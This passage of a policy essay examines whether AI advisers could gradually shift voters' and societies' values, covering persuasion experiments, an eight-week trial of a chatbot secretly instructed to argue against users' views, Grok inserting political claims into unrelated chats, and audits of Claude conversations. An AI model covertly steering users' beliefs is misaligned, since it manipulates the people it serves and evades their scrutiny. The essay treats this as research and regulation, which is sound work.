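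The evidence on wariness is mixed. The donation experiment fits Acerbi's view, as does Rahman and colleagues' finding that people took up what was relevant to their own questions. But wariness works best against claims that a person can recognise and reject, and the chatbots in that study were instructed not to make any. How much participants liked or trusted a chatbot didn't reliably predict how far their values moved, which is hard to reconcile with people choosing carefully whom to learn from. Warnings didn't protect the people who used biased writing assistants, and Brazilian viewers had fewer children after watching soap operas they knew were fiction.

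Even a model that favors the same kinds of stories people do is some cause for concern, because people tend to like stereotypes and alarming news. The model could spread such content much faster than people would by themselves. Culture might then keep moving in a familiar direction while people hear less variety.

Acerbi's argument is probably strongest for convictions that people already hold and have had to defend. It is less reassuring about questions they haven't considered, or about children, who have few earlier beliefs to check anything against. All participants in the experiments described here were adults.

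### The study that nobody has done

All of these experiments gave people an hour or less with a chatbot, and the longest follow-up was about two weeks. Both Rahman and colleagues and Teng and colleagues call for longer studies. Short studies could miss small effects that add up over many conversations. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 0.45 standard deviations and 95% of that fades at once. The remaining shift of about 0.02 would be far too small for a study of 200 people to detect. If these shifts added up, fifty conversations would move the person by more than a full standard deviation. The existing evidence is also consistent with no lasting change, because the remaining shifts could fade too or later conversations could push the other way.

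The missing study would randomly assign people to use AI advice regularly or go without it, then follow them for several years. It would measure both the average and the variety of their values, and include relatives and friends who might pick up new attitudes second-hand. If values follow a bell curve, the trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in their standard deviation. That is fifteen times the number of people in Rahman and colleagues' whole experiment.

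Finding people to go without AI is already difficult, since Teng and colleagues estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. An easier design would let everyone keep using AI and vary only how it answers. For two years, when users asked about an ageing parent, the AI would mention the burden on the carer first to half of them and the duty to the parent first to the other half. Researchers could then see whether the two groups' values had moved apart and whether values within either group had become more uniform. But only an AI company could run this study on enough people, and it would have to steer its own users on purpose.

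## Elections as a test of the two kinds of protection

Democracies already protect individual voters, and they also protect the election as a whole, even where no individual has been wronged. A law against threatening voters protects each voter. A law against buying votes protects the election, because the voter who takes the money agreed to the deal and may be pleased with it, but the deal harms everyone else. Limits on campaign spending also protect the election, since they apply even when every advertisement is honest and nobody who saw one has a complaint. Because elections end in a count, we can also ask how large an influence would have to be to change the result.

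### Persuasion under good conditions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI and political opinion, with 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. In a follow-up on GPT-4o one month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

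Models were more persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that framed their appeals around the listener's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

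The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it became no more convincing. An individual guarantee would forbid false claims, but a company could probably obey it and keep most of its models' persuasive power.

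This power is not limited to the largest companies. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade someone most, and had a small open model that can run on a laptop send that reply each time. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

It is harder to change people's minds about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* on experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai,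 2025) reports that the chatbots moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of that shift remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, according to Science in Poland.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the chatbots' effect was measured in points on a scale of support, not in votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

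In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures, probably because most people had firm opinions about Trump but few had thought much about psychedelics. Moral questions probably differ in the same way. A chatbot would struggle to change public opinion on abortion, but might have more success on a question few people have considered, such as what they would owe a parent who lived to 120.

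Human persuaders may not be able to keep up with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

### Why daily life is different

All these experiments guaranteed that a political conversation would take place, but outside a study someone has to start one. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A company that wanted to steer its users without being noticed would have to wait for them to bring up politics.

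Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

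| | Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | Same shift if people were voting on a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point figure could easily be due to chance. The comparison favors the open conversation a little, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before any of it could fade. If that effect faded as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left after a month, which is still four times the hidden effect.

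The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, although Velez and colleagues had picked the topic because it connects with jobs and money. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise basic income saw more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

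Some of the effect may have worn off. The shift was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had within a week. People selected themselves into these groups by what they talked about, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the fading that Rahman and colleagues saw in their study of advice about personal dilemmas.

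Real campaigns have other features that these studies lack. Voters hear from rivals, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and can ignore any source they like. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are the hardest to change. A chatbot that seems biased loses some of its influence, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In the field experiment, users of the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

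Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could go further and retrain the model itself. They also pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so their study can't show how far a country would move if a chatbot pushed everyone the same way. And 0.034 is not far below the shift of 0.05 that changed one vote in fifty in the earlier example of a law on parents' care.

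These results are a problem for the view that an individual guarantee is enough. The guarantee would forbid hidden AI persuasion, which had little effect, but permit honest, open persuasion, which was very effective. Defenders of the guarantee can fairly reply that open persuasion needs a willing listener and gives opponents something to answer. That reply holds as long as few people want to talk about politics with an AI.

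### What voters asked in 2026

In mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the November midterm elections, mostly to look up candidates' positions and check facts, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults described in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). About half of adults didn't use chatbots at all in February, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). In Verasight's April poll, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

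Records of actual conversations show a similar pattern. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data Anthropic released on how people used Claude in April and May. Politics accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, the same share as home furnishing. Most political conversations produced an explanation or a summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%. In late September, Anthropic found that about one American conversation in 200 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

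These are small shares of a very large number, and some of the people behind them relied heavily on the chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Others used chatbots for minor local races that newspapers barely cover. A chatbot is most useful in these races, but it also has the most influence there, because the voter has few other sources and no firm opinion.

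The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case in which a chatbot did recommend a candidate. A liberal voter in Los Angeles wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated. The advice was a reasonable answer to the tactical question she had asked. But if ten thousand liberals asked the same question and got the same answer, Raman would lose votes to Bass for a reason unrelated to either woman's policies.

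In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong as well as recommending candidates. An individual guarantee, or ordinary consumer law, is better suited to these errors than to a political lean. A person who misses the vote because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline can produce the conversation and show how it harmed them.

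Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that people become more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Reinforcing voters' leanings would harden opinions on both sides and might leave the result unchanged, in which case the vote count wouldn't reveal the effect.

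Campaigns used the same technology openly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "pretty against AI", had chatbots text voters for him, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, and campaigns use some of them to try to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) explains that they also record what each voter cares about, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Some people in the texting business expect these systems to revolutionise campaigns, while others think political texts are annoying and of limited use, with or without AI.

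Election law provides fairly clear ways to deal with a campaign, which has a candidate, a budget, and opponents who can buy the same software and push back. An assistant with an unintended political lean has no candidate behind it. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT for bias to keep its answers politically neutral, but a company can't correct a lean it hasn't noticed, and a candidate who suspected one would have nobody to accuse of campaigning. If several companies' assistants lean the same way, their errors don't cancel out.

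### Sixty thousand votes

Suppose 10 million people vote and 30% of them consult an assistant first. As a result, 1% of those 3 million change their vote, all from candidate A to candidate B. Each of these 30,000 people takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap between the candidates changes by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

The assumptions are generous. The share of Americans who used chatbots for election information was nearer 8%, and people who switch would normally go both ways. The effect shrinks accordingly:

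| Voters who consult an assistant | How those who switch divide | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | All towards B | 60,000 votes (0.6 points) |
| 30% | 60% towards B, 40% towards A | 12,000 votes (0.12 points) |
| 8% | All towards B | 16,000 votes (0.16 points) |
| 8% | 60% towards B, 40% towards A | 3,200 votes (0.03 points) |

Few elections are close enough for the last row to matter, though some are.

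None of the 30,000 voters who switched can show that they were wronged, because each asked a question, got an accurate answer and made a decision. The other 2.97 million can't either, since their votes didn't change. Candidate A has lost something, but a candidate has no right to anybody's vote, and A couldn't name a single voter who switched because of an assistant.

The shift doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. If B's policies were better for those voters and the assistant helped them see it, the election worked as it should, and a newspaper that explained the same policies would have had the same effect. The shift is troubling only if it came from a habit of the assistant's that is unrelated to the candidates' merits, such as mentioning the incumbent first. The vote count would be the same either way, so someone has to examine the assistant's answers to tell which happened,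 for example by swapping the candidates' names and asking again.

### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, a court stepped in to protect an election as a whole. In the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, yet videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok. Elena Lasconi took the other place in the runoff, beating the prime minister by 2,740 votes out of more than nine million.

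The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of intelligence files. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, and more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The summaries compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had run it.

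On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. It held that undeclared money and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI had broken election law, manipulated the vote and denied the candidates an equal chance. The judges didn't find that anyone had tampered with the count, and they didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

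The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, responded in January 2025 with an urgent report on when constitutional courts may cancel elections. It set out general conditions without ruling on the Romanian decision. A court should act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules. It should specify which laws someone broke, give the evidence, and explain why the violations may have affected the result. Secret intelligence alone isn't enough, because outsiders can't check it. The Commission accepted that breaches in online campaigning could justify cancelling an election, but thought them especially hard to prove.

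Later events first complicated the case, then strengthened it. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax officials had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party said it had never meant to promote Georgescu. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot, which he denies, to cause unrest after the annulment. They also presented further evidence of a Russian-linked online operation.

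By then the country had voted again. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a nationalist who backed him, won about 41% in the first round in May 2025 but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who got about 54%. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result too, alleging foreign interference, and the court refused.

The annulment protected the election as a whole, because no voter had to prove that a video had misled them. But the court also threw away the votes of more than nine million people, most of whom had not voted for Georgescu. Iohannis stayed in office after his term ended and resigned in February under threat of removal. Many Romanians concluded that the establishment had cancelled an election because it disliked the winner, and this was hard to rebut because the court's public evidence was thin.

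A second vote also couldn't recover the result Romania would have had without the TikTok campaign, because cancelling a result influences voters too. People voted in May after five months of argument about the annulment, with different candidates on the ballot, and anger at the court may have added to Simion's 41%.

A court probably couldn't use the same remedy for the 60,000 votes. Romania's court could point to laws on campaign money and transparency, but an honest assistant with a slight lean breaks no such law. Under the Venice Commission's conditions, a court shouldn't annul a result unless it can name a violation. So the existing protection for society as a whole would fail here, along with the individual guarantee, unless a legislature had already made rules for assistants.

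### Safeguards that don't need a polling day

A court cannot annul a change in a society's moral values as it can an election. If people in a country come to feel less obligation to their ageing parents, there is no result to cancel and no earlier date to return to. Restoring the old values would mean persuading people again, which is itself steering.

Rules on fair treatment of candidates don't transfer well either. Broadcasters can give rival candidates equal time because the candidates are on an official list. Nobody keeps a list of permissible views about what children owe their parents, and whoever drew one up would have the kind of power that opponents of a cultural guardian fear.

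Election disclosure rules do have an equivalent for AI assistants. Voters can find out who paid for an advertisement whether or not they object to what it says, and companies could likewise publish the instructions they give their assistants on moral and political subjects. Outside auditors could also check the assistants' answers. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so an auditor who regularly asks the same questions could see when the answers change. This would catch a company that starts to push a policy, but not a lean that was there from the start, because the answers wouldn't change. To detect that kind of lean, an auditor would need a test like the University of Waterloo's, which presented chatbots with the same plan as a new proposal and as an existing policy.

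Campaign spending limits suggest another rule. They restrict how much one side can promote its message, whatever that message is, and some countries apply them for months before a vote. A similar rule for AI would limit the share of a country's advice that comes from one system, or from several that behave in nearly the same way. It would not require an official view about parents, and it would work in any year. But it would also restrict a company merely for being popular, which is harder to justify than restricting a rich candidate.

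The most useful safeguard in elections is probably the next election. If an assistant's political lean puts the wrong mayor in office, voters can choose another in four years, and most mistakes don't justify annulling the result, as Romania did. Changes in a society's values come with no scheduled chance to reconsider them. A public vote on the rules for AI advisers every twenty years, like New York's on whether to hold a constitutional convention, could provide one, but people would judge the rules by whatever values they had absorbed by then, possibly from the advisers themselves.

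The secret ballot may carry over best. It protects voters from angry landlords and discourages vote-buying, because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Private conversations with an assistant would do something similar for people whose moral views are changing. A girl in the pastor's congregation could ask about evolution without her elders finding out, and a man could say he still thinks he should take in his mother, even though all his friends have stopped believing in that duty.

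## Whether protection of a whole society can be measured and enforced

To enforce a guarantee protecting a society's values, someone would first have to find out whether AI had changed them. A court or regulator would then need a rule for how to respond.

### Searching one conversation at a time

AI companies keep records of what their systems tell people, so one way to look for steering is to search those records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

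They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people let the AI make their moral judgements or personal decisions. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

| What could go wrong | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
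|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| The AI's moral judgement replaces the user's | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| The user acts on the AI's script against their own values | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with such potential got more approval than average, so a company can't rely on user ratings to detect these problems.

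This kind of monitoring suits a guarantee that protects individuals. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me". In those cases, an investigator could read exactly what Claude had told them.

It would miss the imagined case almost completely. On the scale for moral judgement, a conversation scores "none" if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing one. The advisers in the imagined case do this, so they could score "none" in every one of several hundred million conversations. The problem is a habit that the answers share, which nobody can find by judging each answer separately.

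Sharma and colleagues also couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, and could confirm a harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. So their finding no replaced moral judgements is weak evidence that there were none. They accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment in individual conversations. They call for interviews, studies across many sessions, and randomised trials.

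The same records would be more useful if researchers pooled them. They could take a million conversations about ageing parents, count how often Claude mentioned the carer's burden first, and see whether the figure changed with each new model. This would show whether the advice leaned one way, but researchers would still need to ask people about their values to learn whether the advice had affected them.

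### Finding someone to compare with

Long panels, which survey the same people every year or two, can track values directly. Suppose that over five years the average sense of duty to parents falls from 6.0 to 5.6 among people who take AI advice and from 7.0 to 6.8 among people who don't. The first group's average fell by 0.2 points more. Comparing the declines instead of the final scores accounts for that group's lower starting point. But if its members are younger, their views might have changed faster anyway. Researchers can check for this using surveys that began before 2022, if those surveys covered the right values.

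Staggered releases partly avoid this problem, because when people get the technology depends on where they live. La Ferrara and colleagues studied Brazilian soap operas this way. AI companies usually release a model across a whole country at once, but they could give each new version to randomly chosen regions six months early. That would show how the new version's influence differed from the old one's, but not how either compared with having no AI.

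The cleanest comparison would leave some people without AI at random, but even this fails if users influence non-users. Suppose half the people in a town get an AI adviser, which moves each of them by 0.05 standard deviations. Everyone in the town, with or without the adviser, then moves by another 0.05 because the people around them have changed:

| | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with the adviser | 0.10 |
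| People without it | 0.05 |
| The town's true average shift | 0.075 |
| What a researcher would infer from comparing the two groups | 0.025 |

The researcher sees a difference of 0.05 between the groups and, because only half the town has the adviser, concludes that the town as a whole moved by 0.025. The true shift is 0.075, three times as large. The estimate is too low because AI also changed the people without the adviser, who were supposed to show what would have happened without AI.

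Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning whole towns, then comparing towns where half the residents have the adviser with towns where nobody does. This takes far more people. If everyone surveyed were independent, about 2,800 people on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.075. But people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If 2% of the variation in values lies between towns and researchers survey 200 people in each, they need about five times as many people (1 + 199 × 0.02), or roughly 70 towns of each kind and 28,000 people in total.

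Nobody is likely to keep 70 towns free of AI for several years, and attitudes also spread between towns through newspapers and the internet. A more practical trial would give every town the adviser and vary only which consideration it mentions first, by town instead of by user. Most of the spillover would then stay among people who got the same version. However, the trial would measure only the effect of that ordering and miss any influence the two versions shared. Once nearly everyone uses AI, such shared influences will be very hard to measure, because the only people left for comparison will be those who avoid AI, and they are unlikely to be typical.

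### An index of human influence

Trials are slow and a regulator would want regular readings in the meantime. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for this purpose. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The weights *w* add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would choose them. Here is an example with equal weights:

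| Score | What it measures | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to work made by humans | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what to show people that a human meaningfully oversees | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with other people and not with AI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture | 0.7 | 0.9 |
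| **Index** | Average of the four | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Humans have lost most of their remaining control over what others see, but the index hasn't changed because AI's output has become more varied. Different weights would change how much a gain in one score offsets a loss in another, but a gain could still hide a loss.

Sahoo therefore adds a trigger for each score. If any of the four falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months, a regulator must investigate and the companies responsible must justify themselves. With a limit of ten points, the fall in selection from 0.3 to 0.1 would trigger an investigation if it happened within a year. But a score that fell by three points a year could go from 0.9 to 0.3 in twenty years without reaching the limit, even though the index is meant for gradual change. Sahoo also proposes warning levels at which an assembly would have to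 reconsider its rules. These could detect a slow fall if the assembly set them high enough.

The diversity score has a different weakness, which is that it can rise when human culture loses variety. Sahoo measures variety by entropy, which is the logarithm of the score that Wright and colleagues used for chatbots' claims. He divides the entropy of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture and caps the result at 1. Suppose human culture has four equally common outlooks, for an entropy of 1.39. If 70% of what AI produces reflects one outlook and 10% reflects each of the others, its entropy is 0.94 and the score is 0.68. If people then absorb AI's outlook until human culture has the same 70-10-10-10 split, the score rises to 1, even though the AI has not improved and society has lost much of its variety.

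This also affects his diversity floor, a minimum score that companies would have to meet. Sahoo acknowledges that human culture may become less diverse and says the assemblies would then have to reset the floor. They could instead compare AI with human culture in a fixed year, but the rule would then penalise AI for reflecting changes that people had made themselves. Companies could also meet the floor easily but uselessly, because an AI adviser that gave each user a randomly chosen moral outlook would score very well.

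More fundamentally, the index measures how much humans are involved in culture, not whether anyone is steering it. Globo's soap operas had human writers, and human executives decided what to show, so Brazil would have scored close to 1 for production and selection while the programmes lowered its birth rate. The imagined case would also score well on participation, because people who spend 1% of their social time with an AI adviser score 0.99, even if they make their most important decisions in that time.

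### Who would resist

Sahoo would give the main decisions to permanent citizens' assemblies. Their rotating members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised communities. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles and issue binding rules, which courts could review for violations of basic rights. A new class of AI product with cultural influence, such as a companion app, would need approval before its release.

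AI companies would object to this, and to reporting every quarter on how their products affected the index. So would many elected politicians, since the assemblies could bind regulators and would allot seats by a community's "cultural stake" rather than its number of voters. Ordinary users might dislike the measurement. To calculate participation, Sahoo wants surveys backed up by logs from people's devices. He promises privacy rules, but a government that knew how long each person talked to friends and to machines would have a powerful tool for surveillance.

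Some people in the communities the assemblies are meant to help would resist them. An assembly that asks what a community values may get its leaders' answer and make that answer harder for dissenters to change. Sahoo recognises this risk, and also that organised interests could capture an assembly. He relies on renewal, rotation and outside scrutiny to limit both risks. Musicians and writers would probably support him, because he would make AI companies share licensing revenue with human creators.

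He offers a short proof that a new class of product does no cultural damage while it awaits approval. The proof is valid but doesn't show much, since a product that nobody can use can't affect anyone. Requiring approval for new products also gives no protection from the general advisers that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### The rules already in force

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or "a group of persons", whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect. The technique must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably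 likely to. Because a technique must meet all these conditions, the ban wouldn't cover honest advisers who mention one consideration first, which is neither subliminal nor deceptive. *Recital 29* adds that ordinary lawful practices in fields such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

It is too early to know how well the ban works. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, though authorities had been able to enforce it only since August 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

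The Act also requires companies to manage "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code explains how they can comply, and companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025). The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that signatories must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, which it defines as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This comes closer to a societal guarantee than Article 5 does, because it concerns whole populations and includes persuasion as well as deception. But "strategic" and "targeting" both suggest that somebody is trying to influence people, which nobody is doing in the imagined case.

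Signatories must also look for other risks to "society as a whole", and the code lists being hard to reverse as one sign of a systemic risk. A company could therefore decide to investigate slow changes in values. But it could also justify not doing so, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could also have a habit of mentioning the carer's burden first.

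The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to civic discourse and elections. It also lets approved researchers request data from these companies, which they could use for the kinds of study described above. These duties apply to an AI adviser only if regulators classify it as a platform or search engine. The Act also doesn't define how much damage to civic discourse is too much.

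The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, has the broadest wording. Article 5 commits states to measures that seek to protect their democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. This could cover a population whose AI advisers all lean the same way. But the convention lets each state decide how to deal with private companies, creates no court of its own, and allows any state to withdraw.

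Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that EU law is built around illegal content, defective products and identifiable harm to individuals, whereas AI can affect a society through many lawful, individually harmless interactions. Product authorities supervise products and platform regulators supervise services, but "societal risks have no single regulatory owner".

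The report compares this to early European chemical regulation, which dealt with one substance at a time and missed the combined effect of many exposures. It recommends treating collective risks as systemic risks under existing law, assessing in advance how products will influence behaviour, and giving regulators access to companies' data. It also recommends that regulators adopt a new rule only once there is evidence that they can measure its effects.

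Kommerskollegium is more convincing about the legal gap than about the size of the danger. The large experiments it cites concern social networks rather than AI advice, and it concedes that researchers still disagree about how much filter bubbles matter. It does show why chatbots may be harder to audit than social media feeds. A feed usually has a stated target, such as viewing time, which an auditor can inspect. A chatbot's tendency to confirm what people believe emerges from training on human preferences, so the system may contain no such target.

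The report also compares Europe with China, where the state controls what algorithms show people and so can intervene quickly against lawful but harmful influence. It describes China's model as incompatible with democratic values. If Europe tried to close this gap by giving one authority broad power over influence, it would create the guardian that opponents of cultural protection fear.

### What the developers promise

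AI companies' own principles cover some of what the law leaves out. Besides its warning about homogenising views, Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to damage the structures that support good public debate and self-government. Claude is meant to weigh these concerns against other considerations. The document's absolute prohibitions cover catastrophic acts, such as helping to build weapons that could kill huge numbers of people or helping a small group to seize extreme and illegitimate power, and don't include gradual influence over opinion.

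The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. The company also says it won't allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. These rules would forbid a campaign to change a country's values. They fit the imagined case less well, because it involves a habit that nobody intended rather than an agenda. Anthropic's warning about homogenisation is closer to the problem, since it concerns the combined effect of many conversations.

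Training doesn't necessarily make a model follow such principles. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The answers it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked without it. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader made mistakes, so this is only modest evidence. But it suggests outsiders should test what a model does as well as read what its developer promises.

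### Which of these tools could be permanent

A permanent rule has to work for AI systems that nobody has built yet, and people will have to live with any mistakes in it. This is a reason not to make the numbers permanent, including the weights in Sahoo's index, the triggers, the diversity floor and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users. Legislators would need to review them every few years, as supporters of renewable rules propose for the details of any protection. A regulator that tests each of the four scores once a year at the usual 5% significance level should also expect a false alarm about every five years, even if nothing has changed. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry rather than automatically ban a product.

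A general ban on deceptive and manipulative AI could be permanent, because people are unlikely to regret it and enforcing it doesn't require an official view of which values are right. But lists of specific forbidden practices need revision. The EU added two practices to its original eight in July 2026, less than 18 months after the first bans took effect, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Courts would also have to keep updating what counts as "manipulative" as AI became more persuasive.

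The assemblies are a harder choice. A permanent right for citizens to question AI companies and demand answers would be fairly safe, but permanent power to decide which AI products suit a culture would not. Even with members chosen by lot and regular renewal, whoever dominated an assembly could use it to entrench their own preferences. Developers' principles can't support a permanent guarantee, since a company can rewrite them, change owners or close. But companies can also improve their principles quickly, and a law could require them to publish every version so that outsiders could see what had changed.

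The best candidate for a permanent societal guarantee is probably a duty to keep checking whether AI is steering a society's values. Independent researchers would have a lasting right to test widely used AI systems, compare regions that received different versions, and publish their findings. Society would remain free to change its values in any direction. The guarantee would still be useful if today's indicators turned out to be poor, because researchers could replace them. The right would need firm limits, including a ban on giving governments records of named people's conversations, and the studies would cost money even if researchers found nothing.

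Such a duty would also need to start early. Researchers can't go back and ask people what they valued before they began taking advice from AI, so a country that waits until it sees a problem may have nothing to compare its values with.
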